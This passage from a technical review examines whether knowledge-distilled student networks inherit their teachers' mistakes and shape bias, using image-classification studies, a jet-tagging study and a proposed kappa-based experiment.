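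The main obstacle to matching the teacher was optimisation. A ResNet-20 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. When the student's starting weights were a mixture of random weights and 25% of the teacher's final weights, it still converged to a different, worse solution, but with 37.5% it reached nearly 100% agreement. Starting from the weights the teacher had before training made almost no difference to agreement on test images (77.1%, against 77.2% from a random start).

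In the two-cue example, the student at least matched its teacher on the training photographs. Real students often do not manage even that.

Matching the teacher more closely does not always make a student more accurate. In self-distillation on CIFAR-100, students trained on less data agreed less with their teacher but were more accurate than it was, so they must have avoided some of its mistakes. By contrast, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students that gained more from self-distillation also agreed more with their teacher, including in experiments with small training sets, although agreement never reached 100%.

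### Mistakes corrected and mistakes added

Agreement is an average over all images, so it does not show on which images the student and teacher differ. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) took each image and compared the probability $p$ that the two networks gave to the teacher's top label, on the scale $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Among the quarter of test images on which the teacher was least confident, the student's confidence fell faster than the teacher's in all 18 image experiments. The slope of the best-fitting line was between 1.03 and 1.60, where 1 would mean that the two fell at the same rate.

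Nagarajan and colleagues then grouped the images by whether each network had classified them correctly. The images on which the student gave the teacher's label too little probability were roughly those that at least one network got wrong. The student corrected some of its teacher's mistakes and made new ones on images the teacher had classified correctly. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that these images resemble several classes at once.

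The scatter plots that show this give no counts, but the accuracies show whether students corrected more mistakes than they added. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 taught by another ResNet-56 reached 74.6% accuracy, against its teacher's 72.5%, so the mistakes it corrected outnumbered its new ones by about 2% of the images. For a ResNet-18 taught by a ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet, new mistakes outnumbered corrections, also by about 2% of the images.

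Their explanation starts from the fact that gradient descent learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. In linear regression, a network trained for a time $t$ has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of a pattern of strength $\lambda$. A student learns from a teacher that has itself learned only part of the pattern, so its fraction is the product

$$(1-e^{-\lambda t_{\text{student}}})(1-e^{-\lambda t_{\text{teacher}}})$$

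Suppose the teacher and student both train for a time of 3. The student then learns 90% of a pattern of strength 1 but only 7% of a pattern of strength 0.1. A network trained on the true labels until it learned 90% of the strong pattern would learn 21% of the weak one. If some of the teacher's mistakes come from weak patterns, such as those needed to memorise a few mislabelled images, the student should copy few of them. An experiment with 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels deliberately changed fits this account. The teacher had low confidence on the mislabelled training images, the student had even lower confidence, and the student's test accuracy was about three points higher than the teacher's.

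The plots do not compare the distilled students with independent ones, so they cannot show how many of the repeated mistakes were inherited.

### A direct test for inherited mistakes

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) make this comparison on a large scale in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. The 2026 revision covers 4,189 models trained on seven datasets of images, sound and text. Most of the experiments use self-distillation. They trained three teachers for each combination of architecture and dataset, then ten students per teacher at each setting. The settings put 10%, 50% or 90% of the loss on the teacher term, with a temperature of 1.

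They used two controls:

- An independent student has the same initial weights as the teacher and trains on the true labels, with the images in a different order.
- A student in "random control distillation" trains with the usual distillation loss, but its "teacher" always gives every class the same probability. In spite of the name, nothing about these labels is random. They discourage overconfidence and contain no information about the teacher.

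The second control tests whether soft labels can help a student without passing on anything from the teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues count knowledge as transferred only if most of their measures of similarity to the teacher improve significantly over both controls.

They then divide the test images into those the teacher classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. If $A$ is the fraction of a group on which a network gives the teacher's label, the two changes are

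$$\Delta_{\text{correct}} = A_{\text{correct}}^{\text{distilled}}-A_{\text{correct}}^{\text{control}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{incorrect}} = A_{\text{incorrect}}^{\text{distilled}}-A_{\text{incorrect}}^{\text{control}}$$

They call the transfer negatively asymmetric if $\Delta_{\text{incorrect}}$ is the larger.

The clearest image results come from ResNet-50s on TinyImageNet. One set of teachers trained on the ordinary images and the other with RandAugment, which randomly distorts each training image. The table gives results for the first teacher of each set.

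| | Ordinary teacher | Augmented teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy on training images (%) | 99.98 | 84.0 |
| Teacher's accuracy on test images (%) | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| Disagreement with teacher: independent student | 0.153 | 0.196 |
| Disagreement with teacher: best equal-probability control | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| Disagreement with teacher: distilled, 10% weight | 0.152 | 0.188 |
| Disagreement with teacher: distilled, 50% weight | 0.151 | 0.154 |
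| Disagreement with teacher: distilled, 90% weight | 0.151 | 0.136 |
| Rise in agreement on teacher's errors, 90% weight | about 0.2 points | about 12 points |

The ordinary teacher passed on almost nothing to its students because it had fitted its training images so well that its soft labels were nearly identical to the true labels. The augmented teacher was more accurate on new images but made many mistakes on its training images, and its students repeated far more of its test mistakes than the controls did. The pattern was similar for three ResNet-18 teachers on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. All three were about 95% accurate, and the one that had fitted its training images least well had the most influence on its students.

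Students of the augmented teacher gained almost no accuracy from this resemblance. With 90% of the weight on the teacher, they reached 64.2%, compared with 64.0% for the independent students and 65.7% for the best equal-probability control. Soft labels that contain no information about the teacher can therefore help a student more than the teacher's own.

### What the new shared mistakes replaced

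The published figures also show, roughly, what the students of the augmented teacher would have answered without it. Overall agreement rose by 6.0 points. The teacher was right on 63.9% of the images and wrong on 36.1%, so

$$0.639\,\Delta_{\text{correct}} + 0.361\,\Delta_{\text{incorrect}} = 0.060$$

When $\Delta_{\text{incorrect}}$ is 0.12, $\Delta_{\text{correct}}$ is about 0.026. The student and teacher then share a wrong label on about 4.3% more of the test images and a correct label on about 1.7% more, with both percentages taken over all test images.

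The students' accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, but the share of images that both they and the teacher got right rose by 1.7 points. The share that only the students got right must therefore have fallen by about 1.5 points. So about a third of the new shared mistakes replaced correct answers, and the rest replaced different mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues do not report κ, but it rises by roughly 0.07 on these numbers. κ does not capture most of the effect because it does not change when a student switches from one wrong label to another.

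### Why mistakes might transfer more

Mason-Williams and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the gradient of the loss. With weight $\alpha$ on the teacher, true label $y$, and $p^{s}$ and $p^{t}$ for the student's and teacher's probabilities, the gradient for the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = (1-\alpha)(p^{s}_k-y_k)+\alpha(p^{s}_k-p^{t}_k)$$

For a wrong class, $y_k$ is 0 and this becomes $p^{s}_k-\alpha p^{t}_k$. When the teacher gives that class some probability, the loss pushes the student to do the same, more strongly as $\alpha$ increases.

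The gradient is zero when the student's probabilities equal the mixture $(1-\alpha)y+\alpha p^{t}$. Suppose the teacher assigns a training picture of a cat probabilities of 0.6 for lynx and 0.3 for cat. At $\alpha=0.5$, the student's target is 0.30 for lynx and 0.65 for cat, so it learns to favor the correct label, but without full confidence. At $\alpha=0.9$, the target is 0.54 for lynx and 0.37 for cat, so it learns the teacher's mistake. The lynx target exceeds the cat target once $\alpha$ is above about 0.77.

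The teacher term in the training loss pulls the student towards the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. This explains well why students copy more mistakes when that term has a heavy weight or when the teacher misclassifies training images. Distillation increases agreement more on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers, even though the term pulls equally hard towards both, because the true labels already teach the correct answers. A student trained without a teacher learns most of those, so a distilled student has little left to gain there.

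### How much of the asymmetry is room to rise

If an independent student already agrees with the teacher on 95% of the images the teacher gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, distillation can raise agreement by at most 5 percentage points in the first group and 40 in the second. Comparing the share of disagreements that distillation removes in each group is therefore fairer than comparing the gains in points.

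For the augmented TinyImageNet teacher, distillation removed 31% of all disagreements between student and teacher (6.0 of 19.6 points). If it removed the same share on the images the teacher got wrong as on those it got right, a 12-point rise in agreement on the teacher's errors would require that the independent students had disagreed with the teacher on 39% of its errors and 8.5% of the images it got right. These values are consistent with the published accuracies, which allow disagreement on the teacher's errors to be anywhere from about 31% to 50%.

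Distillation raised agreement with the teacher by 12 percentage points on the teacher's errors and by 2.6 points on its correct answers, a nearly fivefold difference. If independent students disagreed with the teacher on 31% of its errors, distillation removed 38% of those disagreements and 20% of the disagreements on correct answers. If they disagreed on 50% of its errors, distillation removed 24% of those disagreements and practically all of the disagreements on correct answers. Measured as a share of the disagreements that could be removed, the effect was therefore at most about twice as large on errors, and distillation may not have favored errors at all. Determining whether it did would require the independent students' agreement rates on each group of images.

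This affects only the claim that mistakes transfer *preferentially*. The 12-point rise is measured against both controls and is strong evidence that a student can inherit its teacher's particular mistakes.

### Smaller students, temperature and a planted mistake

Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested students smaller than their teachers. When they distilled an ordinary ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, the student's predictions differed from the teacher's on 49.7% of the images, compared with 49.8% for the independent ResNet-18. The predictions of a second ResNet-50, which started from the same initial weights as the teacher but was trained without distillation, differed on only 15.3%. Architecture, accuracy and initial weights together affected agreement with the teacher far more than distillation did.

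On ImageNet, the same pair of architectures did show an effect. With 90% of the weight on the teacher, disagreement fell from 26.4% to 23.5%, and agreement rose more on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers. The student's accuracy also rose, from 68.0% to 70.3%, which could account for much of the overall fall in disagreement. Mason-Williams and colleagues report this experiment for only one teacher.

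At a temperature of 2, the effect on disagreement disappeared at this weight (26.4% again). In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, however, agreement was higher at a temperature of 4 than at 1. One possible reason is that Stanton and colleagues multiply the teacher term by $T^2$. Mason-Williams and colleagues mention this factor in their explanation but leave it out of the loss they print, and without it a temperature of 2 would also have weakened the teacher's influence. Another possible reason is that Stanton and colleagues' teachers gave nearly all the probability to one class on their training images, so their labels contained little extra information until a higher temperature softened them.

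A student's capacity also affects how much it copies its teacher's errors, at least for text. When Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the width of a small language model, the widest students gained over five times as much agreement with the teacher's errors as the narrowest did, and 2.4 times as much with its correct answers. A small student may avoid some of its teacher's mistakes because it lacks the capacity to reproduce them.

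They also planted a mistake so that its source would be clear. They trained a teacher language model on text in which "tha" replaced every "the", then counted how often its students completed "th" as "tha" on a set of test prompts. The teacher wrote "tha" 454 times, and independent students wrote it about 106 times. The teacher's students wrote it 106 times with 10% of the weight on the teacher, 199 times with 50%, and 436 times with 90%. The mistake did not measurably transfer at the lowest weight, but nearly all of it did at the highest. Similarly, the stylized teacher passed on far more of its shape bias when it was weighted heavily.

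### Mistakes that only one teacher makes

A particle physics study adds a control that the image studies mostly lack. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled six teachers into five small students that recognise jets (sprays of particles in a detector) that come from top quarks. They set each network's threshold to accept half of the true top-quark jets, then counted the background jets it accepted by mistake.

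All 30 distilled students repeated more of their teacher's mistakes than the same models did when trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. A general effect of soft labels could not explain this difference, because it would affect both teachers' students in the same way.

Distillation nevertheless removed many more mistakes than it added. When trained alone, a small transformer student wrongly accepted 303 background jets that the strongest teacher, a pretrained transformer, rejected. When distilled from that teacher, it accepted 100. Among the background jets the teacher wrongly accepted, the student accepted 211 when trained alone and 235 when distilled. Distillation therefore added 24 of the teacher's mistakes while removing 203 that the teacher did not make. The TinyImageNet students did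 not benefit this way, because their teacher was no more accurate than they were.

These counts also show that the comparison can be distorted when agreement starts high and has little room to rise. The test set has about 200,000 background jets, and the teacher wrongly accepted about 310 of them. Distillation raised the student's agreement with these mistakes by about 8 points, from 68% to 76%. On the jets the teacher correctly rejected, agreement was already above 99.8% and rose by only 0.1 points. This is a strongly negative asymmetry by Mason-Williams and colleagues' definition, even though distillation removed two thirds of the student's disagreements with the teacher's correct answers and only about a quarter of its disagreements with the teacher's mistakes.

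## Whether teacher and student agree on cue-conflict and other altered images

When a student and its teacher give the same wrong label to an ordinary photograph of an animal, both may have relied on the animal's fur, both on its outline, or each on a different cue. Altered images narrow the possibilities, because a sketch has an outline but no fur, and a cue-conflict image combines one animal's outline with another's fur. Ojha and colleagues tested whether distillation makes a student agree with its teacher more often on such images, which neither network had trained on.

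### Agreement on five kinds of altered image

VGG-19, a convolutional network, was the teacher for a ResNet-18, and the transformer Swin-Base was the teacher for the smaller Swin-Tiny. All training used ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table gives the percentage of images on which student and teacher gave the same label, right or wrong, averaged over two students. The order in each cell is independent student / logit matching / Hint / contrastive distillation.

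| Test images | Number | VGG-19 → ResNet-18 | Swin-Base → Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 800 | 33.6 / 37.6 / 37.2 / 40.5 | 51.4 / 56.9 / 52.6 / 54.2 |
| Stylized | 800 | 21.7 / 28.8 / 27.2 / 30.8 | 33.8 / 38.4 / 35.2 / 34.8 |
| Silhouettes | 160 | 12.8 / 31.3 / 10.0 / 37.8 | 22.5 / 27.5 / 26.9 / 26.3 |
| Edge drawings | 160 | 26.3 / 31.3 / 29.7 / 35.0 | 50.0 / 57.8 / 54.4 / 50.6 |
| Cue-conflict | 1,280 | 22.8 / 29.3 / 27.7 / 30.9 | 37.3 / 42.6 / 38.5 / 39.2 |
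| Ordinary photographs | 50,000 | 75.6 / 77.2 / 76.5 / 78.4 | 88.8 / 89.4 / 89.0 / 89.0 |

Agreement on altered images rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons. On the cue-conflict images, ResNet-18 gained 5 to 8 points, well above the margins, which were about 2 points or less for both students. Swin-Tiny gained 5 points from logit matching but only 1 or 2 from the other methods. On stylized images, too, only logit matching clearly raised Swin-Tiny's agreement.

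It is unclear whether the largest rise in agreement was on silhouettes or edge drawings. The results table lists the rise from 12.8% under silhouettes, but the text describes a rise from 12% to more than 30% on edge drawings. Accuracies from the 2020 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the text is right. VGG-19 and ResNet-18 recognised 46% and 47% of the silhouettes but only 28% and 20% of the edge drawings, and two networks trained without distillation would probably agree less on images they find harder. Both sets have only 160 images, and the logit-matching result has a margin of 5 points.

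Contrastive distillation worked best for ResNet-18 and logit matching for Swin-Tiny. This difference may be due more to the settings than to the methods. As printed, the teacher term in logit matching had a weight of 0.1 for ResNet-18 and 0.9 for Swin-Tiny, while the contrastive term had weights of 1.2 and 0.8, respectively.

### Why agreement rises less on ordinary photographs

The same students gained at most 2.8 points on ordinary photographs. Ojha and colleagues suggest that altered images leave more room for improvement, since the independent ResNet-18 already agrees with VGG-19 on 75.6% of the photographs.

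Their numbers fit this explanation closely. Contrastive distillation removed 11% of ResNet-18's disagreements with VGG-19 on ordinary photographs, 10% on sketches, 12% on both stylized images and edge drawings, and 11% on cue-conflict images. The exception is the column labelled silhouettes, at 29%. Logit matching removed 7% on ordinary photographs and 6 to 9% on the altered images, again apart from silhouettes. Distillation therefore seems to affect most altered images about as much as ordinary ones. The 2.8-point gain on photographs is small but real, because the margins of error there are below 0.1 points.

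### More agreement without more shared errors

A student can agree more with its teacher simply by becoming more accurate. Suppose a teacher labels 50 of 100 sketches correctly, and a student trained without the teacher labels 30 correctly. If their successes are statistically independent and their wrong labels never match, they agree on about 15 sketches, the ones both label correctly. Under the same assumptions, a distilled student that labels 50 correctly agrees with the teacher on about 25. Error consistency (κ) is 0 in both cases, because the errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

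Ojha and colleagues report no accuracies for the altered images, so readers cannot calculate κ from their results or tell how much of the rise comes from accuracy. They also did not test students of a different teacher, which might have moved towards VGG-19 nearly as much.

The low percentages are partly due to the large number of labels. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* gives a κ of 0.71 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on silhouettes, with outputs grouped into 16 categories. Combined with the 2020 accuracies, this implies that the two networks are both correct on about 43% of the silhouettes. Ojha and colleagues' untaught pair agreed on far fewer, so their networks evidently chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. With that many labels, if the teacher classifies an image as "tabby" and the student classifies it as "Egyptian cat", they count as disagreeing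 even if both relied on the cat's outline.

A student can agree more with its teacher on cue-conflict images without using shape more. In the 2020 comparison, VGG-19 named the shape on 15% of these images and ResNet-18 on 19%, so a ResNet-18 that became more like VGG-19 would, if anything, name the shape less often. Ojha and colleagues do not report the shape bias of these students or test agreement with either of their strongly shape-biased teachers.

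### Published networks that learned from a teacher's labels

In *Partial success*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 52 published networks with 90 people on 17 kinds of altered image, including the five above. Three of the networks had learned from another network's labels. One, Noisy Student, is a very large convolutional network whose teacher labelled 300 million pictures. The other two are semi-weakly supervised networks (SWSL), whose teacher labelled 940 million. The table compares these three with networks that had no teacher, averaging κ and accuracy over the 17 kinds of image.

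| Network | Training images | Teacher | κ with people | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 1.3 million | No | 0.208 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M | 14 million | No | 0.240 | 65.4 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | Yes | 0.211 | 67.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, ordinary | 1.3 million | No | 0.182 | 59.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, SWSL | 940 million | Yes | 0.237 | 69.8 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | Yes | 0.169 | 82.9 |
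| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 400 million | No | 0.281 | 70.8 |

The SWSL ResNet-50 is 12 points more accurate than the ordinary one, but its κ with people is only 0.003 higher. That difference is far too small to mean anything, given the wide intervals Klein and colleagues found when they reanalysed these data. BiT-M, a close variant of ResNet-50, had a higher κ without a teacher and with about a seventieth of the images. The SWSL ResNeXt-101 improved more over its ordinary counterpart, but it is also wider and had about 700 times as many training images.

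Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 networks and more accurate than the people tested, yet its κ with people was lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's. The gap in accuracy limits κ and may be part of the reason. Noisy Student also trained on distorted images, and augmentation can change a network's shape bias whether or not it has a teacher. None of the other 51 networks had the same design, so there is no independent student to compare it with.

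Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues plot shape bias but don't print the scores. Even exact scores would not separate the teacher's influence from that of data, size and noise. The κ values also compare each network with people rather than with its teacher, so a student that closely copies its teacher could still have a low κ.

A network's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its κ with people on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images. More accurate networks did not have higher κ on the other 12 kinds of image. If a distilled student names the shape in more cue-conflict images, its errors on them will therefore tend to be more like people's, whatever caused the improvement.

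### A ResNet-50 trained on CLIP's labels

The same work includes a small distillation experiment that avoids the problems of size and data. CLIP, which learned to match web pictures with their captions, had the highest κ with people. To test whether better labels explained this, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues used CLIP to relabel the 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on CLIP's top answers and another on its full soft labels, without using the original labels.

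The students classified 63.5% and 64.6% of the ordinary validation photographs correctly, well below the usual 76%. Neither improved much over the ordinary ResNet-50 in accuracy on altered images or in consistency with people. CLIP's image network has the same ViT-B/32 design as the transformer whose shape bias did not transfer to ResNet-18. Here the students were trained only on the teacher's labels, so a low teacher weight cannot explain why they improved so little.

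It is less certain whether the soft-label student matched CLIP closely. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues conclude that it did from a KL divergence of 0.001 between the two. If they averaged over the 1,000 classes as well as the images, a common software default, the divergence per image would be about 1, which is a poor match. They also do not report the students' shape bias or their κ with CLIP. The experiment shows that CLIP's labels did not make a ResNet-50's errors much more like people's, but the student may still have copied some of CLIP's mistakes.

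CLIP's resemblance to people may also depend on something a ResNet-50 cannot easily reproduce. A ResNet-50 trained as CLIP's image network did poorly on most altered images, so neither the training method nor the labels were enough to produce that resemblance.

### Teachers adjusted to match human judgements

Some recent work deliberately gives the teacher a human-like property. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) linearly transforms the features of a large vision model so that they predict human judgements of similarity. These judgements come from a task in which people see three pictures of objects and pick the odd one out.

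The adjusted teacher predicted 61.7% of the human choices. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%, so the teacher achieved 85% of the possible improvement over guessing. It then generated many odd-one-out judgements, and various pretrained students learned to match them. The students' scores rose by 21% to 74% of their starting values. Training on a teacher's judgements can therefore make similarity judgements more human-like in networks that were originally trained in quite different ways.

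*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) uses the same kind of test, with 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. It measures the similarity of two pictures as the dot product of the model's features for them. The pictures are ordinary ones, in which a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat. A student could learn from either cue that cats resemble dogs more than trucks, so a higher score on the test does not show that it relies more on shape.

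### Measuring κ between a student and its teacher

No published study appears to report κ between a teacher and its distilled student on cue-conflict images. In the closest comparison, Gavrikov and colleagues measured κ on these images between vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and the image networks inside them, and found that the two made similar errors. But a vision-language model receives its image network's features directly, whereas a distilled student must learn to imitate its teacher.

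Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues give κ between an ordinary ResNet-50 and four other networks. None of these networks taught another, so the values may serve as a baseline for a student trained independently of its teacher. One of the four, BagNet-9, uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels.

| κ with an ordinary ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylized | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
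| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The stylized ResNet-50 had a lower κ with the ordinary ResNet-50 than VGG-16 or the transformer did on all five kinds of image, although BagNet-9's κ was lower still on sketches and silhouettes. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues think that flexible networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. The stylized ResNet-50 is a better teacher than a ViT for a distillation experiment, because its errors differ more from those of a student trained without a teacher.

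The value of 0.27 depends partly on how often each network names the shape. The ordinary ResNet-50 names it on 18% of the cue-conflict images. If the stylized one names it on half of them, their κ cannot exceed 0.36. Distillation can therefore raise a student's κ just by making the student name the shape more often.

Klein and colleagues offer a way to reduce this problem. If the reference network is right on exactly half of the images, κ equals the share of its outcomes that the other network copies, whatever the other network's accuracy. For a teacher, one would select equal numbers of images on which it does and does not name the shape. κ then becomes a simple difference:

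$$\kappa_{\text{shape}} = P(\text{student names shape}\mid\text{teacher does}) - P(\text{student names shape}\mid\text{teacher does not})$$

If a student names the shape on 200 of the first 500 images and 75 of the other 500, κ is 0.40 − 0.15, or 0.25. If an independent student names the shape on 130 of the first 500 and 60 of the other 500, its κ is 0.14.

### The missing experiment

A full test needs more than an independent student, because soft labels, a general preference for shape and one teacher's particular decisions could each raise κ. Two teachers, A and B, with the same design and stylized training images but different random starting weights, would separate the effect of a shape preference from that of one teacher's decisions. A third teacher, an ordinary ResNet-50, would show the effect of soft labels in general. All the students would be ResNet-18s trained on ordinary photographs,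 and each student's κ would be measured against teacher A. The values below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Student | κ with teacher A | What the increase would show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.14 | |
| Taught by the ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.15 | Effect of soft labels in general |
| Taught by stylized teacher B | 0.20 | Effect of a preference that A and B share |
| Taught by stylized teacher A | 0.25 | Copying of A's particular decisions |

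If the last two rows were equal, the student would have inherited a preference for shape but none of A's individual mistakes. The ratio of shape to texture answers could not show this. The shape and texture rates should still be reported with κ, because the two kinds of measure can diverge, as they did for the ResNet that Tuli and colleagues fine-tuned.

Repeating the calculation for texture would count an answer as positive when it names the texture class. Unlike the usual κ, this version distinguishes a network that calls the repainted cat "elephant" from one that calls it "truck". It would show whether a student still chooses the texture class on the same images as its teacher, or just gives more answers that match neither cue.

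A stylized teacher classifies few images by texture, so a balanced set for that calculation would be small. If it classifies 10% of 1,200 images by texture, the set would have only 240 images, 120 classified by texture and 120 by shape. Researchers could enlarge the test by making the cue-conflict images that Geirhos and colleagues left out in 2018. Their objects and textures can be combined into 7,200 pairs from different categories, which would give a balanced set of about 1,440 images at the same rate. Because these images reuse 160 objects and 48 textures, the bootstrap should resample objects and textures as well as images.

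For shape decisions, 1,000 balanced images would give a margin of about ±0.055 on the difference in κ between two students, if the students differed in outcome on a fifth of the images. The significance test that Klein and colleagues provide would not be enough, because it tests whether two networks are more consistent than independent classifiers, and even networks that never taught each other usually pass. The comparison needs a bootstrap of the difference in κ between the distilled and control students.

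κ would also vary between training runs. If its standard deviation across runs were 0.03, ten students of each kind would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.03. Each kind of distilled student should be trained with both a low and a high teacher weight, for as many passes as the independent students. Teacher and student should also see the same crop of each photograph. Beyer and colleagues got the best results when they also blended pairs of photographs, using the same blend for both networks. The independent students would need the same crops and blends, because cropping or blending alone could change shape bias.

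Adding ViT-B/32 as a fourth teacher would also test heavy distillation from a transformer. With four teachers, two weights, ten students for each combination of teacher and weight, and ten independent students, the experiment needs 90 training runs. Each ResNet-18 experiment took Ojha and colleagues two to three days on one consumer graphics card, so eight such cards could train all the students in three to five weeks.
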